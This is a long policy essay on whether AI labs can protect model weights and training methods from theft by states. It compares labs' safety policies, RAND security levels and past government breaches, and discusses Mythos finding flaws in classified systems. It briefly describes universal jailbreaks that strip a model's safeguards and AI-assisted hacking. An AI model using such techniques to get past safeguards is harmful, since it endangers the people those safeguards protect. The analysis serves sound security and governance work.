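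China has put great effort into stealing other secrets. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) cites China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure suppliers, and of 22 million US personnel records. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022.

However, China may not need to steal AI. Its openly published models are closing the gap with American ones, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind, and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the gap at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. If China can catch up in under a year through its own research, it might prefer to use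 its best spies elsewhere.

Chhabra replies that six to nine months of superior hacking ability matters a great deal. The labs' internal models are often more capable than the ones they release, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the incentives to steal them are strong. These arguments about motive make a top-priority operation plausible, but they can't show that Beijing has ordered one.

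### Whether the labs can stop a state on their own

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Outside assessments reported in December 2026, which Anthropic disputes, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Inviting outsiders to find flaws is good practice, and the break-in doesn't prove that the researchers could have reached the model weights. But a state can put far more resources into an attack than a small firm can.

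The labs have improved their security. Anthropic's security team, for example, grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. A larger team can fix many weaknesses, but it will struggle to tell whether its defences would stop a state. Companies usually test their defences by hiring professional hackers, who can't legally plant a spy, threaten an employee or tamper with a supplier's product. Ladish therefore thinks labs need help from the government's own attackers.

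Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them were its top priority. The expert estimated that only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft below 10%. This is one person's guess, and governments lose secrets too. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the NSA began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files.

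### Whether it is too early

Harris and Harris write that security "can't be bolted on later", because secure buildings, chips and supply chains take years to prepare. According to Aschenbrenner, a lab that came close to superintelligence without them would have to either continue and let China steal the result, or stop until its defences were ready and risk losing its lead. Training methods need protection earlier than weights, because researchers are already developing the methods that future models will use.

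If the forecasts are wrong, much of the money would go on protection nobody needed yet. Harris and Harris reply that infrastructure for AI would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away. Their argument is reasonable for power supplies and ordinary data centres, but a shielded room is worth much less if no state is trying hard to listen in.

Cheap measures are easier to justify under this uncertainty. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He thinks perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one AI breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them. The trading firms show that a private company can keep short secrets from competitors, but not necessarily from a state that is willing to threaten employees' families.

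### Why the market pays too little

A lab has reason to protect its models, which are very expensive to train, but it bears only part of the loss if someone steals them. Suppose a theft would cost a lab $1 billion in lost business and the country $20 billion in lost advantage, and a defence that would prevent it costs $5 billion. On these invented figures, the defence is worth buying for the country but not for the lab. If several labs hold similar secrets, a thief needs to rob only the least secure one, so the country could still lose much of its advantage even if one lab paid for the full defence.

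Ladish and Aschenbrenner both call this a tragedy of the commons. Ladish thinks commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders knew China could get in but expected little punishment from the government, whereas they would lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

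CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that some business models could create more demand for safety and security than others. Customers might therefore change labs' incentives, but their demands may not lead labs to protect model weights. A bank that uses an AI service, for example, mainly cares about its own data and loses little if a foreign state copies the model.

Aschenbrenner also addresses labs' fear that strict security would slow them down. If it slowed research by 10 per cent, a lab that adopted it alone might fall behind its rivals, but if every American lab adopted it, none would lose ground to another. The country would keep its lead, with research at 90 per cent of the speed. Without strict security, he argues, it would lose that lead because China would steal everything.

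The comparison depends on how much China would steal. Suppose the goal is to maximise the progress that stays exclusive to the United States. If China would otherwise take half of all new methods, security that slows progress by 10 per cent is worthwhile only if it cuts the stolen share below about 44 per cent, which is a modest requirement. But if China would take only a tenth, even perfect security would only break even with the same slowdown.

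The slowdown could also exceed 10 per cent if good people left. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weights, replied that SL5 would affect only small groups, because most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights. This is convincing for weights but less so for training methods, which many more researchers use every day. Aschenbrenner wants all research staff to work in SCIFs.

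### Secrecy and state control

Strict security would also give someone a great deal of power. Ladish favours government involvement but is "quite worried" about a government monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever. Harris and Harris want controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The state already has considerable leverage. US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

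Defence-grade security could also reduce outside scrutiny. The public has learned about weak security at the labs largely from employees who talked. One former researcher told Gladstone that labs were already trying to crack down on staff they suspected of speaking to the government. Compartmentalisation would leave each employee with less to report, and secrecy laws could make reporting a crime.

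Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on excessive government secrecy, nevertheless thinks transparency can't stop espionage. He proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated, requiring developers of intermediate-risk models to disclose safety evaluations while keeping weights and new algorithms secret, and requiring military-grade protection only for high-risk models. Outsiders could still scrutinize the intermediate models. They would most want to check the safety of the high-risk ones, but the methods there would be state secrets, so the plan would need cleared inspectors independent of both the lab and the agency guarding it.

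### How the 2024 predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's warning that the labs were not on track to keep out states has held up well. He also predicted that the government would eventually find the situation unbearable and demand a crackdown. Officials now take more interest, and Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset. But the crackdown on lab security has not come. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still said that safeguarding models was the companies' responsibility (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

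He expected American labs to pull years ahead and openly published models to fall far behind, which hasn't happened so far. His prediction was conditional on the labs keeping their secrets, so he could blame the narrow gap on theft. China's own research could also explain it. Harris and Harris themselves credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three new techniques that together made its computing more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them.

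The boldest prediction in *Situational Awareness* was that American labs would leak crucial AGI breakthroughs to China within one to two years, a period that ended in June 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether it came true, partly because a theft of ideas might leave no trace and partly because the paper never specified which breakthroughs would count.

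## The labs' case for stopping criminals first and states later

Most frontier labs publish a safety policy that ties a model's protection to how dangerous it is. The company promises stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the weights once a model reaches a certain capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 policies and capability thresholds in nine.

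Anthropic has explained its position in the most detail. It thinks today's models are dangerous mainly in the hands of criminals and terrorists, so it protects them against theft by those groups. It accepts that future models will need protection from states, but says no lab can promise this alone. It argues that a lab that stopped to build such defences would fall behind less careful rivals, and that some of the defences need government help. Critics reply that the promise of protection against states has grown weaker as the models that would need it have come closer.

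### What each company promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have similar documents. The table uses 2025 editions for the five companies other than Anthropic, and later editions may differ. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

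| Company and edition | Capability that triggers stronger security | Security promised | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automation of AI research | At least its present level, ASL-3, for weapons; no set level for automated research | Recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry, but does not commit to it alone |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; faster AI research; automated AI research | SL2 for the misuse risks, SL3 for faster research, SL4 for automated research | Recommends these levels to the whole field |
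| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Its own "High" standard; no RAND level | Has not defined a "Critical" standard and would halt development until it had; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "Critical" contribution to a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking | Protection at "Critical" only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
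| Microsoft, February 2025 | "High" or "Critical" risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | At "High", protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | Says that security for "Critical" models still needs development |
| xAI, August 2025 | No separate trigger for security | Protection against a motivated non-state thief | Makes no equivalent promise about states |

Of the six labs, only Google DeepMind attaches RAND levels to its own thresholds, and none names SL5. DeepMind's levels for misuse are low. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, although RAND designed SL2 to stop only individual professional hackers. These levels are minimums, so Google's actual defences may be much stronger, but the policy does not commit the company to more.

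The other companies' promises are harder to compare because Microsoft and xAI name the attackers they want to stop, while OpenAI lists the kinds of controls it would use, such as access management and audits. An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's list whether those controls would stop a foreign intelligence service.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 called for hardened security against non-state attackers and some defence against states. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

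In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its list of required ASL-3 measures with a requirement to be highly protected against most attackers. It included criminals, terrorists and corporate spies among these attackers, but included state programmes only if they used broad techniques that did not single out Anthropic.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope again. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded before were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

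Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-4 security would protect model weights from state-level thieves. The policy made ASL-4 the minimum for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, but Anthropic had not yet written the standard, so the measures it would include were unknown.

Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and protection against states is in the second category. The July 2026 version recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. One is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The other is automated AI research.

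Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI had probably doubled the rate of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together normally improved models ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would improve them 81-fold.

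At that threshold, the policy recommends that every developer have a strong argument that theft of its model, even by thieves backed by a leading state, would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by such states, but not their top-priority ones. A model that can do the work of a whole research staff could become a top priority, so SL4 may not be enough to support the argument. The recommendation excludes attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. For example, labs would not have to guard their weights against each other if they all followed the same strict rules.

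Anthropic's plan for automated research sets no security level. The company instead promises to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development so that AI can search them for threats. These measures may be useful, but completing the research would not necessarily enable Anthropic to stop a spy service.

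### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed three groups that are "explicitly out of scope" for ASL-3:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state and the ability to build attacks from zero-days;
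- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

The report gives a plain reason: defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The term is misleading because the definition does not mention skill or training. It includes an ordinary engineer who can ask for access in a normal week, and a foreign service would want to recruit that kind of engineer. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to defend against insiders, so Anthropic could fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, despite the similar names.

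Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, reported that an appendix again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. According to the post, Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of defending against them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the appendix the same way and objected that ASL-3 was no longer enough for the company's best models.

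Anthropic's admission of its own weakness is credible because it does the company no commercial good. Its claims about rivals are less reliable, since it can't inspect their defences and benefits if readers think the whole industry has the same gap. Still, other evidence points the same way. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported the outside assessments of December 2026, and its headline described a weakness that Anthropic had acknowledged in its own reports that February.

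Anthropic may still defend against attackers it considers out of scope, since the scope only covers those against whom it is willing to claim strong protection. In October 2024, for example, it planned to sweep for hidden listening devices and use fake model weights that would expose anyone who opened them. Both measures could catch a state's agents as well as criminals.

### Matching security to the danger

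Anthropic excluded states from ASL-3 partly because of the harm it designed the standard to prevent, which is a model significantly helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Few such people could steal a model from a guarded data centre, and they wouldn't need to if someone found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. One jailbreak posted online could give thousands of people access to the model without its safeguards. Anthropic argued in 2025 that relatively few of its employees might be able to steal the weights, so the possibility of insider theft did not change this risk much.

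The argument for stopping criminals first is fairly strong when the concern is amateurs making biological weapons. A state that wants such weapons can hire biologists, and it has little reason to pass a stolen model to terrorists. But the stolen copy might still leak, and Anthropic could not withdraw it, whereas it can patch a jailbreak.

The argument also leaves out Aschenbrenner and Rosen's worry that a rival state would gain military or economic power. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, but a theft could erase much of the United States' lead in AI without causing a catastrophe as the policy defines it. Someone who cares mainly about that lead would want strong security earlier than the policy requires.

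Hacking is the hardest case for this approach. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have thresholds for it in the editions above, but Anthropic's policy has none, as ai.rud.is points out. Anthropic responded to the danger by holding back its Mythos models from general release and later offering the public Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more filters to block dangerous requests. Those filters work on requests that pass through Anthropic's service. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without the filters, so the release plan does not protect against spies. Since no threshold in the policy depends on hacking ability, Mythos's skill at hacking did not trigger stronger security for the weights.

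Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave hacking out of the core risks. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to count as one, but thinks a company has to deal with the danger in practice.

Matching security to present danger also assumes that a lab can recognise the danger in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, the announcement of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was difficult. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution, which it could do because it could have ASL-3 ready within a reasonable time. A lab can't do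 the same with state-proof security if the buildings and chips take years to prepare.

The threshold for automated research may also be close. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic tests its models on research problems that its staff have already solved, leaving out those Mythos Preview could do reliably. It thinks a model that could diagnose 85 per cent of them might be able to replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and an internal model called Model 2 in the report scored 62.8 per cent. Test scores may not translate directly into the ability to do a job, and Anthropic says it can't yet replace its researchers. But in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate such work as soon as early 2027.

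### Why no lab wants to go first

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because it thought safety depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused to build stronger protections while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

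Theft makes the problem worse, because a state can steal a similar model from any lab that has one. Suppose three labs hold equally capable models, and a state has an independent 50 per cent chance of stealing from each in a year. The chance that it gets at least one model is 87.5 per cent. If one lab spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the chance only falls to about 76 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to about 14 per cent. On these invented figures, a lab might consider heavy spending pointless unless its rivals did the same. Google DeepMind made a similar point in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

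The argument is much weaker for a lab that is ahead. If only one of the three has the most capable model, whether that model is stolen depends on that lab's security alone, and cutting the risk from 50 to 5 per cent matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, is probably the best model in the world. If he is right, Anthropic can't excuse weak protection of Model 2 by pointing to a rival with an equally good model and worse security.

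Anthropic partly accepts this. The policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks, it will match their overall level of protection or delay until it can.
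- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover the situation that currently seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to. It also warns that it will often not have enough information to tell which case applies. Labs keep their security measures partly secret, so a lab would find it hard to get strong evidence about a rival's defences without an inspector both companies trust.

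The competitive argument also applies more to some measures than others. Moving all research to an isolated network could slow a lab down every day. Background checks on new employees, or a second approval for access to weights, would cost money and cause minor delays but would be unlikely to make a lab fall behind. Competition is therefore a reason to postpone the most disruptive parts of defence-grade security, but not every measure that would help against a state.

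Anthropic's third reason is that some protections are beyond what any company can achieve. Its announcement cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a fair reason not to commit to SL5, but the policy recommends roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Anthropic presumably declined to commit to SL4 mainly because of the competition.

Anthropic has also become less confident about isolated networks, one of the main components of SL5. In May 2026 it wrote in its roadmap that initial discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It still planned to finish the first phase of its research into them. If Anthropic is right about both the networks and the timing, the first model that a state would make it a top priority to steal could be developed before the defence RAND recommends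 for it is ready.

### Whether the promises hold when they bind

An obvious criticism of Anthropic's policy is that the company can change its rules shortly before they would constrain it, so they don't really bind it. Anthropic first promised some defence against states at ASL-3, then postponed serious protection to ASL-4, and finally made that protection a recommendation to the industry, before any of its models had officially reached the point where ASL-4 would apply. It also excluded more insiders from the scope of ASL-3 just before that standard took effect.

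Mowshowitz takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect a lab to change the threshold or find another way round it. He would also expect a lab to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold, even when it hadn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release. But he argues that the purpose of setting rules in advance is to hold to them when a company under pressure has every reason to persuade itself that they no longer fit. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

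Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI that dramatically speeds up research does not meet the doubling test if other factors slow progress enough to keep its overall rate steady. Anthropic argues that progress may simply continue at the same rate in such a case, and that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, but the change is unhelpful for security because a foreign state would still gain a great deal from stealing a model that makes its researchers dramatically faster.

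Anthropic answers the general charge by pointing out that it always described the policy as a living document. It says detailed lists of measures for future models proved too rigid. It adds that it could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it said openly that it could not meet the higher levels alone. In its view, the first policies did produce results, since ASL-3 led the company to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

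Anthropic now offers disclosure instead of firm promises. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and grades its own progress towards the goals in the roadmap. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now thinks they reveal a lot of alarming information that the company did not have to publish. But Anthropic can't disclose everything about its security, because details could help an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic listed ten protections for its weights in the August report and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

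An outside expert with the full text could judge those caveats, but the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and its redactions prevent readers from assessing the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not ask for one of the August report. Each year a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its defences work.

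Anthropic has already postponed one of the roadmap's public but non-binding goals. It planned to finish the first phase of its research into exceptional security by 15 May 2026, but ten days before the deadline it moved the date to 30 September because it wanted the same staff and money for a broad improvement of its existing defences. It explained the change on the roadmap page, and the choice may have been right, since attackers look for the weakest point. But the target date for the broad improvement is 1 July 2027, some months after the earliest date on which Anthropic thinks AI could automate its research.

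Anthropic also says that voluntary policies are not the best way to settle the matter. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed legal duties for companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Rules for all the leading American labs would remove much of the disadvantage any one of them faces against the others by going first. They would not bind developers in China, so the fear of losing a race to a less careful rival would remain.

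## The case that a determined state will get in under any standard

Anthropic won't promise to keep out the most capable states because it thinks no company can do so alone. Some security specialists think nobody can keep them out, whatever standard a lab follows and however much the government helps. If they are right, much of the money spent on trying to stop these states would be wasted, and labs and governments should prepare for what happens after a theft.

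### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Among the experts behind RAND's 2024 report, the most pessimistic view was that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and the most optimistic was that SL3 would stop every attacker. RAND doesn't say how many experts held each view, so either may have been one person's.

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software, and most thought insiders were a significant risk. Their ratings diverged on recruiting or planting employees, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products and picking up stray signals from equipment. They also disagreed about how easily attackers can draw on large stocks of zero-days. Few attackers use these methods and academics seldom study them, so a specialist's opinion may depend on what they have seen at work. Brass-Gershovich and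 colleagues report that at RAND's later workshop on algorithmic insights, some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential.

The protection from SL5's eight layers of defence depends largely on whether they are independent. If they are, an attacker with an even chance of beating each layer has about a 0.4 per cent chance of beating all eight. But an employee whose job takes them through all eight layers doesn't have to beat any of them. If a state has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting any given employee with such access, its chance of recruiting at least one is 26 per cent if 30 people have access, and 95 per cent if 300 do.

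On these invented figures, the number of people matters more than the number of layers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought its copy-resistant interfaces could ease the conflict.

RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But it built its SL5 benchmark from measures it thought engineers could develop without novel research.

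### A file that people use every day

Some security practitioners argue that a file thousands of machines read all day is harder to guard than a secret in a vault. A lab has to load the weights onto its chips, replace the chips that fail, update the software and let researchers run experiments. Each of these jobs needs some path in or out. Even under RAND's SL5 benchmark, which requires "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", the isolated network has some connections.

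On this view, no known set of measures would give a lab even an 80 per cent chance of protecting such a file for two years against one of a leading state's top few operations, and the only sure defence would be not to create the file. That is not a high bar, since a defence that met it would have only about an even chance of lasting six years if the risk stayed constant.

These practitioners also doubt that companies would adopt the measures in full. They describe organisations that ask for very strong protection, reject the only measures that could provide it, and settle for something weaker that they treat as equivalent. Some of the measures also create new problems. For example, SL5 calls for software that the lab has written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source, which makes it harder for a spy to tamper with the software at a supplier. But hardly anyone outside the lab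 will have tested the software it writes itself, whereas many people have already searched popular public software for flaws.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, not an experimental result. The closest thing to a test is the experience of governments, which were guarding secrets from each other long before AI labs existed.

### How governments lost their own secrets

| Case | What the intruder or insider took | How long it went unnoticed | Safeguard that failed |
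|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–46 | The design of the plutonium bomb | More than five years for Klaus Fuchs, the most important spy | Vetting, and loose compartments inside Los Alamos |
| Office of Personnel Management, disclosed 2015 | Background-check files on 21.5 million people, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints | About 11 months | Login controls: a contractor's stolen password was enough |
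| Edward Snowden, 2012–13 | About 1.5 million NSA documents, by a congressional committee's count | Roughly ten months | Limits on what one administrator could copy alone |
| NSA hacking tools, published 2016–17 | Working attack software, including zero-days | Unknown; many of the files dated from 2013 | Nobody has publicly established this |
| US telecoms companies, disclosed 2024 | Call records and some conversations | Probably one to two years | Basic controls, including limits on administrator accounts |

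The Manhattan Project is the clearest example of a top-priority target. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's clearance of him. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist on the project, also passed on information about the design. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could compare their accounts. The project's security staff caught neither of them. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 by decrypting old Soviet telegrams, and the United States never prosecuted Hall.

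Hackers stole security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the SF-86 questionnaires that applicants fill in. In May 2014 the office expelled one group of intruders it had been watching, but a second group had got in that same month with a contractor's password and copied the files over the summer. A spy service with these records would know which cleared employees had money troubles or family abroad, so the breach also made recruiting them easier.

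Snowden, an administrator working for a contractor, gave the files he took to journalists. His leak wasn't an OC5 operation, but a state that had recruited someone in his position could have obtained the same files without the publicity. Limits on network traffic would not have stopped Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who took material home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Prosecutors said agents had seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, an unknown share of it classified. That is 25 times the size of a 2-terabyte model.

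The NSA tools became public when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting them online. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of the published flaws to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's figures. But the security company Symantec later found that a Chinese-linked group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the first posting. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from the traffic of an NSA attack, which would mean the NSA exposed those tools by using them.

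The CIA had a similar loss. An employee took many of its hacking tools, and WikiLeaks published them about a year later, in March 2017. An internal review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the employee had quietly given the tools to a foreign state instead.

The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese operations have also breached Microsoft and the State Department, and that the telecoms breach was so severe that US officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. Neuberger, then at the White House, said that a single administrator account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers.

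In November 2026 an intruder breached a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to gather publicly available information. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reports that no classified information leaked. The network's separation from classified ones may have limited the damage.

### Whether better practice would have helped

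Rich governments with guards, clearances and the power to imprison people have repeatedly lost secrets they badly wanted to keep, and have often found out late. These losses do not prove that SL5 would fail, since none of the organisations involved had anything like it. The personnel office did not require everyone to use multifactor login, which RAND expects at SL1. Snowden could copy files without a second person's approval, which RAND asks for at SL3 for sensitive access to weights.

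A sceptic can reply that large organisations behave this way. The personnel office knew for a year that hackers were after its data, yet it had not put basic controls in place everywhere. A lab in a commercial race might do no better. I think this is the sceptics' best use of the record, but it concerns people's willingness to follow a standard. A lab that enforced every measure would differ from every case in the table.

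Air gaps have also failed at least once. RAND's examples of severe breaches include the Iranian nuclear programme, where the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached machines with no internet connection. However, Stuxnet was a small program sent in for sabotage, and stealing model weights requires getting a very large file out.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often strong defences fail, because they aren't a fair sample. Successful defences seldom make the news, and neither do undetected thefts. RAND writes that most skilled, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, but it cites an earlier RAND report that measured something slightly different, which was how long zero-days last before someone discloses them (nearly seven years on average). Still, seeing no sign of a theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

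### What Mythos did to classified systems

Hacking by AI could make past cases a poor and perhaps overly optimistic guide. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

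Warner made the remark at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The hearing notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology industry association and three from policy research institutes. None represented the NSA or Anthropic.

An unnamed US official gave a narrower account, quoted by the Associated Press in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested the model together through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

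A vulnerability is only a possible way in. An attacker still has to turn it into a working attack, get past any other defences and reach something worth taking. Warner's words imply that Mythos did at least some of this, whereas the official confirmed only that it found vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) makes the same distinction.

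Social media users turned Warner's remark into a story that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency had reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take Warner literally. He wrote that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he regretted leaving out the caveats. His "surely" suggests that he was inferring this rather than reporting details of the test. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, which gave him a reason to choose a striking example.

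The public accounts leave out how many systems the testers tried, whether anyone was trying to stop them and, most importantly, where they started. If they began inside a classified network, the test showed what an intruder or a disloyal employee could do there, but little about whether an outsider could cross the air gap. So Warner's statement is not good evidence that a foreign state could use AI to steal the contents of America's classified systems in a few hours.

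Even in the official's version, highly secure systems contained flaws that an AI model could find in hours. *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, says that AI can speed up the search for bugs in old and custom-built systems, which are hard to modernise. IANS recommends that organisations divide and isolate their networks and improve detection now, while they plan longer-term upgrades. Those measures can help even against flaws the defender has not found.

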